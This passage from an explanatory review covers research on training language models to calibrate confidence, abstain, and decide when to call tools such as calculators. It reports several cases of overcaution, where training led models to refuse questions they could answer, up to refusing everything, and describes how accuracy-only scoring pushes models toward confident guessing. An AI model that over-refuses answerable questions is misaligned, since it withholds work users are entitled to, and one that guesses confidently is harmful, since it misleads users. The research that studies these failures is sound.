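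Confidence based on how often a model's answers agree will be high even when the model makes the same error every time. A model with a false leap-year rule, for example, might give the same wrong date on every attempt, and would probably stay confident in it after training on other tasks. The questions used to train confidence should therefore come from both sides of the boundary it is meant to follow.

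### Training a model to judge its own ability

Some systems only need the model to decide whether to attempt a question. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six open models to choose between solving a problem themselves and delegating it to a stronger system. To label which problems each model could solve, they gave it five attempts at every problem. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

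The rule for maths is lenient because it requires only one right answer in five attempts. A model with a 13% chance of success on each attempt has an even chance of passing. To have an even chance under the ten-out-of-ten rule that Cheng and colleagues used for tool necessity, a model needs about a 93% chance of success on each attempt. A model trained on the maths labels could therefore take on many problems that it would usually get wrong.

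The team compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce given responses. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on maths. Macro-F1 measures how accurately the model chose between solving and delegating. It weights both decisions equally and has a maximum of 1.

| Training | Macro-F1 | Problem-solving accuracy retained |
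|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Supervised, decision only | 0.41 | 13% |
| Supervised, with the model's own explanations | 0.65 | 95% |
| Supervised, with a stronger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% |

Training can move the boundary the model has to recognise, because the same network both solves problems and judges whether it can. The model trained on decisions alone lost most of its ability to solve maths problems, so labels from before training no longer showed which problems it could solve. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each trained model five new attempts at every test problem and judged its decisions against those results. After reinforcement learning, the labels changed no more than random variation between attempts would explain.

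Loss of ability explains only part of the difference between the methods. In a further comparison, mixing ordinary maths problems into the supervised training preserved Qwen3-4B's ability and raised its macro-F1 to 0.75, but reinforcement learning reached 0.85.

Matching the share of problems attempted to the share the model could solve was not enough either. One supervised version of Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every problem. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right.

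The decisions partly transferred to new settings. On an unfamiliar set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B trained on maths attempted 91% of the easiest and 6% of the hardest. Training on maths or science also improved decisions about programming problems, raising macro-F1 from 0.36 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.41 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B. Transfer from maths to science was weaker, with a macro-F1 of 0.51 for Qwen3-4B.

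The objection to probes also applies here, because models could make such decisions by recognising problems that are hard for any model. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared the decisions with a rule based on how often another model, OLMoE, solved each programming problem. The rule delegated the same number of problems, but its macro-F1 was 0.05 to 0.06 lower. The decisions also matched each model's own success more closely than they matched OLMoE's success. These results suggest that the decisions draw on some knowledge specific to the model. But OLMoE was the only comparison model, so the results could also arise from anything that made problems hard for both Qwen models but not for OLMoE.

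The decisions were also useful for routing, or choosing which model should answer each question. Qwen3-4B solved 69% of the 490 maths problems alone, and a much larger model solved 86%. When the larger model answered the 73 problems that Qwen3-4B delegated, overall accuracy rose to 80%. Delegating 73 problems at random gave 72%.

### When the model changes and its confidence does not

A model's trained confidence reflects the ability it had when researchers collected the labels. If a later update changes that ability but not the confidence, the confidence becomes misleading. Suppose an update lowers the invented model's accuracy on short sums from 99% to 85%, but the model still states 99% confidence. At *t* = 0.9, it would keep answering them, and its score per thousand requests would fall from 720 to −400. If an update instead raised its accuracy on long sums from 10% to 95% without changing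 its stated confidence, it would still decline the 200 long sums, even though it could now get 190 of them right.

When Yang and colleagues used decisions trained for Qwen3-8B to choose problems for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, the share of problems the smaller model took on exceeded its accuracy by 11 points. With decisions trained for Qwen3-1.7B itself, the gap was 0.3 points.

Updates can also improve a model overall while making it worse on particular questions. In an example from Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), Qwen2.5 correctly calculated a teacher's class fees as $7,425, but the newer Qwen3 answered $2,925. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of several open models and found that no signal best predicted these new errors for every task and update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions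 and simpler maths. On harder maths and programming, comparing the two versions' probabilities more often improved the predictions.

Fine-tuning can make a model's confidence less reliable while barely changing its accuracy, so a developer who checks only accuracy can miss the problem. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) had models list every answer above a probability cut-off, set so that about 90% of the lists would contain the right answer. After they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on a series of tasks, the share of lists containing the right answer fell from 92% to 61% in the worst case, while accuracy stayed within three points of its original level.

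Stated confidence can suffer in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that fine-tuning generally worsened the Brier score on a test of truthfulness. Even a method designed to limit such side effects worsened it by 9.1 points. The timing of an update matters too, since *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the quality of confidence scores could change considerably from one pass through the training data to the next.

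Shihab and colleagues largely repaired the damage without retraining the model. They set aside 200 questions for each task and used them to reset the cut-off after every update. In their hardest series of tasks, this reduced the shortfall from 33 points to about 2, while a single cut-off for all tasks left a shortfall of nearly 6 points. Their tasks were mostly classification and multiple-choice questions, but a developer could do something similar for addition by testing new sums of each length after an update and adjusting the stated confidence to match the results.

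Adjusting a model's stated confidence without retraining can correct the figures on average, but it can't separate cases that the model gives the same figure. Suppose a model states 99% for all eight-digit sums, but after an update it fails whenever a borderline carry occurs. Lowering the figure for the whole group would make it calibrated on average, but sums without such carries would look less reliable than they are. To separate the two kinds of sum, the developer would have to divide the group by number of borderline carries or retrain the model's confidence.

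## How can abstention be trained without teaching a model to refuse too much?

A model can learn to abstain directly, instead of stating a confidence and leaving the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. The training can fail by producing a model that never abstains, even when its answer is wrong, or one that abstains on every question and so withholds its correct answers.

### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

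Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep making confident false statements. An answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which always scores 0. If the invented model abstained on every long sum, it would avoid nearly all its errors, but its test score would fall from 81.2% to 79.2%.

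Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers this way. They doubt that a few extra tests of honesty can offset this while developers compete on the main benchmarks. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises its expected score when a search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues propose instructing the model in the prompt to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and including the scoring rule described earlier, in which a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. (They give the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers and abstains correctly at whatever *t* the prompt sets. A tester can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

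Stating the penalty for a wrong answer rarely led models to abstain if they had not been trained with it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains averages 0. The models tested were from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may respond better.

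### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes the penalty for wrong answers in the reward for reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This is the earlier scoring rule with *t* = 0.5, so the reward favors answering whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the user needs 90%.

The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and compares them:

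advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows how this applies to invented groups of eight responses, with the boundary at 50%.

| Group | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Advantage if right | Advantage if abstained | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
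| Just inside the boundary | 3 | 3 | 2 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Well beyond it | 1 | 2 | 5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Well beyond it, none right | 0 | 2 | 6 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Every answer wrong | 0 | 0 | 8 | – | – | 0 |
| Every response an abstention | 0 | 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The group average is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by eight, so an abstention beats the average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The update therefore slightly discourages abstaining just inside the boundary and encourages abstaining well beyond it. In the second case, the one lucky right answer still gets the biggest boost, but the five wrong ones pull the average below zero.

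In the last two groups, all the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from them. Either failure can therefore persist. For example, a model with a false leap-year rule might give eight wrong answers when asked to add 10 days to 25 February 2100. If it never abstains on such a date, training has no abstention to reinforce.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents. They also tried a small penalty or bonus for abstaining, which in theory moves the threshold to 25% or 75%. The last two columns of the table show scores per 100 questions for users with different values of *t*.

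| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The team concluded that a reward of 0 works best, but they measured the score at *t* = 0.5, which is what that reward trains for. A user who needs 75% accuracy would do better with the bonus. With a reward of 0, that user would do slightly worse than if the model refused every question.

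### When models refuse too much

The two opposite failures both appeared when Wei and colleagues tested models trained on CRAG on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Supervised, correct answers only | 16.3% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 91.3% | 6.4% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 2.7% | 12.7% |

For R-Tuning, the team sampled 256 responses to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if none was right. The trained model refused 91.3% of the maths problems, though it had solved 83% of them before training. Some of these refusals may have been justified, because R-Tuning may also have damaged the model's ability to solve the problems. Supervised training on correct answers alone reduced the share it solved to 16.3%.

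TruthRL avoided both extremes, but it abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and still got 12.7% wrong. This shows that training on facts need not cause refusals in maths, but it is weak evidence that the model learned the limits of its ability in maths.

Refusal rates also vary widely among current models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with the option to abstain. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the right answer was among the choices. The Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36 to 49% and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Abstaining is reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer, so these rates alone don't show which models refuse too much. But replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention only modestly, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models.

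### Larger penalties and sudden refusal

The obvious way to serve a user who needs more than 50% accuracy is to raise the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with five to seven characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. Two-thirds of the puzzles were easy.

With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and its error rate fell below 2%. Some of this was over-refusal, since the model could solve many of the puzzles it had declined. When the team asked the same model again after each abstention, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

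With a penalty of 10, the model almost stopped answering early in training, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 steps. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of the easy puzzles but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up refusing everything.

The trade-off was smoother on competition maths, where the team trained Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but right answers fell from 88.6% to about 63%. The model lost about three right answers for each wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only for a user who minds an error more than about three times as much as they value a right answer.

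### How refusal spreads to easy questions

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical account of how a model can come to refuse questions it can answer:

1. At first the model answers almost everything and loses points on average, as the invented model did at *t* = 0.9.
2. Training makes it answer less often. If one internal tendency affects every question, the losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones.
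3. The model soon produces so few answers that training rarely shows it which ones would have earned points. If it answers 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Their rewards are all equal, so they teach it nothing.
4. Its average reward rises towards 0, the score for refusing everything. A developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as a KL penalty, which ought to pull the model back towards answering. Che and colleagues show that this pull fades too. If the model answers a question with probability *P*, the update to its tendency to answer is proportional to

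*P*(1 − *P*) × (*m* + *k*)

where *m* is the expected score from answering and *k* is the pull back towards the original model. The factor *P*(1 − *P*) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when *P* is 50%, but 25 times smaller when *P* is 1% and about 2,500 times smaller when *P* is 0.01%. The problem therefore doesn't depend on comparing responses in groups, though groups can make it worse.

According to their analysis, discarding the groups with equal rewards and sampling new ones doesn't help. Each update becomes larger but requires proportionally more samples, so the expected effect of the reward per sample stays the same and refusal spreads as before.

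The collapse needs three conditions, and in the models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one prevents it:

- Answering every training question loses points on average.
- The decision to answer depends on a limited signal that all the questions share.
- Abstaining is one of the actions the model can take during training.

A developer can check the first condition before training. At *t* = 0.9, the invented model would lose points by answering everything unless short sums made up about 90% or more of the training questions. At *t* = 0.5, about 45% would be enough. This lower requirement helps explain why TruthRL, with its penalty of 1, could avoid collapse.

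Che and colleagues tested the account on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, using a training mix on which answering every question lost points. The model's first token had to be either a refusal or a marker that an answer would follow. On 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to at most 0.8% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer them.

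In a control, the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 100% in all three runs. This is good evidence that the penalties on hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones.

The collapse isn't always permanent. A 7-billion-parameter model, in the team's only run at that size, collapsed into refusal by step 10 and stayed there for about 6,000 steps. Its median probability of answering then returned to 100%, though the mean reached only 65%.

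### Abstaining only after training

Che and colleagues' repair is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and software withholds answers below the threshold only when people use the model. The reward is

α*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *q* is the reported confidence, and α is the weight on being right. With α = 1, this is the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train stated confidence. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1. For an honest model, a small rise in the chance of success *p* increases the expected reward at a rate of α − 1 + 2*p*. On a long sum with a 10% chance of success, the rate is 0.2 when α = 1 and 1.2 when α = 2, so the larger weight gives the model much more reason to improve on hard questions.

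The repair worked in the same setting where training a refusal had failed. With α = 2, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

The repair requires a confidence report that training can bring into line with the model's accuracy. In these experiments, a probe on the model's activations supplied the confidence, so the results don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well. The repair also needs reliable grading. If another language model grades the answers and gives credit for hedged ones, the reward favours honest confidence less. For sums, dates and conversions, a program can check the answers reliably, provided that the question states its conventions.

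### A stronger signal at the same threshold

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep abstention in training but adjust its advantage according to difficulty. For each group, they calculate *p̂*, the share of attempted answers that are right, and add 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of every abstention.

In the invented group just inside the boundary, three of the five attempts are right, so *p̂* is 0.6 and the adjustment lowers the advantage of abstaining from −0.16 to −0.36. In the group well beyond the boundary, which has one right answer, it raises the advantage from 0.71 to 1.37. The adjustment strengthens the signal but leaves the threshold at 50%, because 1 − 2*p̂* changes sign at the same point as the original advantage. It can't help a group in which every response abstains, because there are no attempts to calculate *p̂* from.

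The adjustment has to come after the advantages are calculated. Adding it to the reward instead raised the group average on hard questions, which weakened the boost for rare right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

Pan and colleagues compared their method, TIAR, with TruthRL on *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of mostly questions with missing information, false premises or no settled answer. Their measure, abstention F1, falls if a model answers questions it should decline or declines ones it should answer. TIAR scored higher on 17 of the 31 datasets, with almost the same accuracy. If the methods were equally good, TIAR would win at least 17 by chance more than a third of the time. Each method also had only one training run, so the evidence that TIAR is better is weak.

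### One model for different thresholds

Neither TruthRL nor TIAR lets a user choose *t*. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, began with the simplest way to allow this. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems, put a random *t* in each prompt using the wording Kalai and colleagues proposed, and set the penalty to match *t*.

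The model's refusal rate barely changed with *t*. It refused too often even at *t* = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, so abstaining can never beat guessing. The team attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many thresholds at once.

Training the model to state a confidence and applying the threshold afterwards worked better. On 100 very hard maths problems, one version had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for a model that received ordinary training and then stated its confidence. With a threshold of 50%, the proportion of problems on which the model gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one was 78% instead of 39%. Accuracy without abstention was 39.5%, slightly higher than the 36.1% with ordinary training.

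The benefit carried over only partly to obscure factual questions. Training on maths raised the AUROC on these questions from 0.56 to 0.70, but the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 46 points.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explain the simplest version's failure differently. They found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards. When a group has two, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty. In a hypothetical group of two abstentions and six wrong answers, the abstentions have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, whether an error loses 1 point or 9. The model therefore gets almost the same training at *t* = 0.5 as at *t* = 0.9.

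Che and colleagues had found the same problem in groups where only one response gives an answer and the rest abstain. In a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty. The effective threshold is therefore 50%, whatever *t* the developer intended.

RLEC, a method from He and colleagues, stops dividing by the standard deviation. Each of the two abstentions then has an advantage of 0.75 when the penalty is 1 and 6.75 when it is 9. But very large penalties can now dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − *t*)^*b*, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and increases *b* from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, the penalties differ enough for the model to learn to distinguish thresholds, and later they are small enough to keep training stable.

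Good evidence supports this explanation. Restoring the division made the model behave almost identically at every threshold again. Keeping *b* at 1 throughout had the same effect, while keeping it at 0 made the abstention rate fluctuate sharply.

With RLEC, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did respond to the threshold. Across eight benchmarks, raising *t* from 0.1 to 0.9 increased its average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave from about 68% to 81%. At *t* = 0.9, accuracy was still about nine points below the 90% the user asked for.

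The next table compares RLEC with ordinary training and with Damani and colleagues' stated confidence. He and colleagues applied the threshold to that confidence afterwards. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below *t*, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. A right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one scores −*t* and an abstention scores 0.

| Model size | Training | Accuracy without abstention | Average shortfall | Score |
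|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 58.2% | 4.9 points | 0.167 |
| | Stated confidence | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| | RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 0.195 |
| | Stated confidence | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

RLEC missed the thresholds by less at both model sizes, but the smaller model scored better with stated confidence because RLEC gave up more useful answers. These figures pool all questions, so the larger benchmarks count for more. On obscure factual questions, RLEC's average shortfall was about 38 points for the smaller model and 37 for the larger.

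RLEC trains abstention as an action, which Che and colleagues advise against, yet the model did not collapse into abstention. One possible reason is that many of its training prompts had low thresholds, and at least a tenth had *t* set to 0, where guessing is always the better choice. Those prompts would have kept the model answering. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

### How much of this applies to sums, dates and units?

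None of these studies trained abstention on questions that varied by number of digits, distance in years or pair of units. Most used general maths problems or factual questions. The closest evidence for a boundary inside one task comes from the logic puzzle experiment, where the solution method stayed the same and only the difficulty changed. It had just two levels of difficulty, so it doesn't show whether a model would start abstaining at the right number of digits.

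*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that abstention can increase with difficulty within a task even without special training. Three models abstained more often on logic problems that needed longer proofs, with a correlation of 0.32. But across the study's datasets, models abstained on 34.5% of the questions that had a definite answer, compared with 85.1% of those whose correct answer was "Unknown".

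Long addition should suit these methods fairly well. A program can generate sums on both sides of the boundary, and accuracy often falls gradually, so many groups would contain both right and wrong answers. Isolated date errors would be harder to train on, because a training set the size of RLEC's, with 30,000 random dates from 2000 to 2199, would include only about four of the ten dates that a false leap-year rule gets wrong.

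## How can a model be trained to hand off at the right point?

Where a model would otherwise have to abstain, it should usually call a reliable tool if it has one. The basic way to train this has three steps:

1. Run the model on many questions without the tool, preferably several times each.
2. Label each question "answer" if the model succeeds often enough, and "call" if it doesn't.
3. Train the model to answer the first kind directly and call the tool for the second.

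The labels depend on what counts as "often enough". The table shows how four rules would label 1,000 requests to the invented model, which correctly answers 99% of 800 short sums and 10% of 200 long ones.

| Rule for labeling a question "answer" | Short sums labeled "call" | Long sums labeled "answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 8 | 20 |
| Right at least once in five attempts | 0 | 82 |
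| Right at least three times in five | 0 | 2 |
| Right all five times | 39 | 0 |

Under the second rule, the 82 long sums labeled "answer" differ from the other 118 only by luck, so the model would train on contradictory examples of the same kind of sum. Wrong answers also lose more points than unnecessary calls. With *t* = 0.9 and the calculator from the earlier calculation, a model that followed the strictest labels exactly would lose about 2 points to unnecessary calls, while one that followed the most lenient labels would lose more than 700 to wrong answers.

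### Calls that make text easier to predict

An early method did not need such labels. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to use several tools, including a calculator and a calendar that supplies today's date. They wrote only a handful of examples for each tool, and the model produced the rest of its training data.

The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and software ran them. A filter then kept a call only if its result made the next words easier for the model to predict:

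*L*(without the result) − *L*(with the result) ≥ τ

Here *L* is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next words a higher probability, and τ is the smallest reduction in loss that counts. The loss without the result is either the loss with no call or the loss with a call but no result, whichever is lower.

Suppose a text states that 37 parcels of 850 grams weigh 31,450 grams. If the model gives that total a 5% chance unaided and 90% after seeing the calculator's result, the loss falls from about 3.0 to 0.1. This drop is larger than a τ of 1, so the filter keeps the call. For "20 + 20 is 40", the chance might rise only from 98% to 99%. The loss would then fall by about 0.01, so the filter would remove the call.

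The filter therefore tends to keep the calls that this particular model needs, without anyone labeling questions as easy or hard. Its weakness is that it treats the text as correct. If a web page contains a wrong total, a correct calculation makes that total harder to predict, so the filter discards the call.

Schick and colleagues report much better results on a range of tasks, often competitive with those of far larger models, and no loss of general language ability.

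### A grey zone around the boundary

Sorting questions into those a model can and can't answer leaves out the cases in between. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats these as a grey zone, where the model has some chance of being right and the resources a tool call uses should determine whether to make one.

They estimate that chance either from the consistency of repeated answers or from the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model gives the greatest common divisor of 957 and 1,537 as 87 in seven attempts out of ten, and as 29, the right answer, in the other three. Judged by consistency, it looks fairly reliable, but its accuracy is only 30%. In the experiments, labels based on the share of correct answers worked better.

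The team also compared two ways of using the estimates. In the first, the training data contain a fixed threshold, and the model either answers or calls the tool. This is fast, but the model needs retraining if the tool's cost changes. In the second, the model gives an answer with a confidence level, and software calls the tool if the confidence is too low. That threshold is easy to change, but the model has to produce an answer before the software can call the tool.

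Xu and colleagues score the results with

utility = accuracy − α × share of questions with a tool call

and set α at 0.2 for a calculator, 0.4 for a search engine and 0.6 for a stronger reasoning model. With a calculator that is right 99% of the time, a call is worth 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, so the model should answer directly whenever it is more than 79% likely to be right. That is a high price for a sum. In the earlier scoring at *t* = 0.9, a right answer is worth 10 points more than a wrong one, so the same trade-off would make each call cost 2 points instead of 0.05. It may suit someone who dislikes waiting, but not a payroll office.

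After training on 10,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B used tools nearly 50% less than fully automatic baselines, with accuracy comparable to calling a tool every time. For arithmetic, the best results came when 40% of the examples contained a call. A larger share made the models rely too much on the calculator, and a smaller share made them overconfident.

A single request can also mix steps that need a tool with steps that don't. *SMART* (2025) built a training set of more than 3,000 questions in three domains and divided each solution into steps that rely on the model's own knowledge and steps that rely on a tool. This format suits requests such as a letter ending a lease in 90 days, where only the date needs a calculation.

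Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) presents MeCo, which computes a score from the model's internal activations and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to call a tool. It is similar to the When2Tool probe described earlier. MeCo made better decisions than a method based on the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked about using a tool, and it also improved models that were already fine-tuned. Fine-tuning alone transferred poorly to unfamiliar tests, so the savings that any of these supervised methods report on familiar tests may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

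### Giving each step its own credit

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use tools by rewarding correct final answers, but a single reward for a whole attempt doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. It encourages a pointless call if the model still gets the answer right, and if the model makes a good call but misreads the result, it discourages both steps.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, address this with a method called CARL. It adds a critic, a component that estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. Training goes as follows:

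1. The original model tries each question five times without tools. Questions it gets right at least once count as solvable, and the rest as tool-dependent.
2. The critic trains on 32,000 of the model's own attempts, half with tools forbidden and half with tools required. It learns only from whether each final answer was right.
3. The model then practises with tools available. CARL divides each attempt into segments: writing a call, extracting what matters from the result, and giving the final answer.
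4. The critic estimates the chance of success at each boundary between segments. The credit for a segment is the change in that estimate, and the last segment's credit is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the last estimate.
5. Training makes segments with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. The critic goes on learning from the new attempts.

Suppose the critic starts at 0.40 for a question about the length of a pipe. The table tracks an attempt in which the model finds the right number but then writes it in the wrong unit.

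| Segment | Estimate before | Estimate or outcome after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool, which returns the right figure | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| Notes the figure in the wrong unit | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

The credits add up to −0.40, the outcome minus the first estimate, which is the same total that a single reward for the attempt would have given. But the good call now gets positive credit. Kumar and colleagues show a similar real case, where the critic's estimate rose after a faithful extraction and fell after one with a unit error.

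An unnecessary tool call gets almost no credit, positive or negative, because the chance of success was already high. CARL has no explicit penalty for using a tool, but the model still learns to skip some calls because they add a little risk without adding much chance of success.

On three benchmarks that require searching for facts, CARL's average accuracy was higher than that of the best competing reinforcement learning method, by 6.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 9.6 points with the 3-billion version. The larger model trained with CARL called a tool on 97.8% of the tool-dependent questions and 38.6% of the solvable ones, compared with 95.4% and 82.6% for Search-R1, the competing method. CARL also answered more of the solvable questions correctly, 87.0% compared with 77.2%.

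Controlled tests on the smaller model support crediting each segment separately. Judging each segment by the final outcome, instead of by the next estimate, cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 48.0% to 40.9%. Placing the boundaries at random points in the text cut it to 42.2%. Without the critic's early training, the average was 39.8%.

The critic separated solvable from tool-dependent questions with an AUROC of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.85 for the smaller. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the critic learns where the model's competence ends, because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. The larger model could solve 97% of the school maths questions alone but only 7% of the hardest search questions. If the figures cover the full pool of 500 questions from each of the five benchmarks, a predictor that knew only which benchmark a question came from would score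 about 0.87 for the larger model and 0.89 for the smaller, where it would beat the critic.

The difference in calling rates, 97.8% versus 38.6%, is more convincing. Both rates come from the same three search benchmarks, and the benchmarks' different mixes of questions have far too little effect to explain a gap that large.

CARL provides little evidence so far about arithmetic. On the school maths problems, the larger model got 91.5% right and called the calculator about once in 25 questions, but the original model got 91.6% right without a calculator. Not using the calculator was almost always the right decision, so the problems did not test the limit of the model's arithmetic.

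The critic's first estimate predicts whether the final answer will be right, with or without help. If a reliable calculator lets the model solve nearly all long sums, that estimate should approach 1 for long sums as well as short ones, and would no longer show where the model needs help. The credit for each segment could still teach the model when to call the calculator.

### Needing a tool and benefiting from it

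The basic recipe assumes that a tool helps wherever the model fails alone. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, test this by separating need from utility. A model needs a tool for a question if its unaided answer isn't good enough. The utility of the tool is

Δ = score with the tool − score without it

A tool call's utility can be zero if the model fails with or without the tool, and negative if the tool turns a right answer into a wrong one. A third consideration, affordability, is whether the gain justifies the resources the call uses.

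The team tested seven models on each question without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose to use. The table shows results for four of the models, with a calculator as the tool. GSM-Hard consists of school word problems with large numbers, and in the squares task, models square numbers of 4 to 40 digits. The last column shows the accuracy each model would have reached by choosing the better option on every question, which is possible only in hindsight.

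| Task | Model | No calculator | Always | Free choice (share of questions with a call) | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | GPT-5.5 | 72% | 75% | 73% (29%) | 76% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 64% | 65% (31%) | 70% |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 52% | 28% | 51% (5%) | 57% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | 2% | 2% (97%) | 19% |
| Large squares | GPT-5.5 | 81% | 100% | 100% (100%) | 100% |
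| | GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 100% | 99% (97%) | 100% |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0% | 66% | 35% (56%) | 66% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% (100%) | 0% |

The calculator helped most of the models on the large squares. On the word problems, where a model also has to work out what to calculate, requiring the calculator made three of these four models worse. Llama 3.2 3B gained 10 right answers from the calculator and lost 219. On the squares, it called the calculator every time and got nothing right, although it plainly needed help. The calculator can do these sums, so the failure must lie in how the model used it. Llama's losses are too large to be due to chance, though the 512-token limit on responses may have hurt some models.

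Wu and colleagues also trained a probe on each open model's activations to predict when the model needs a tool, and used the probe to decide when to call it. This often improved on the models' own choices, especially when calls were limited. But with Mistral on GSM-Hard, it raised the share of questions on which the model called the tool from 5% to 43%, and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. A more accurate estimate of need can make results worse if the model uses the tool badly.

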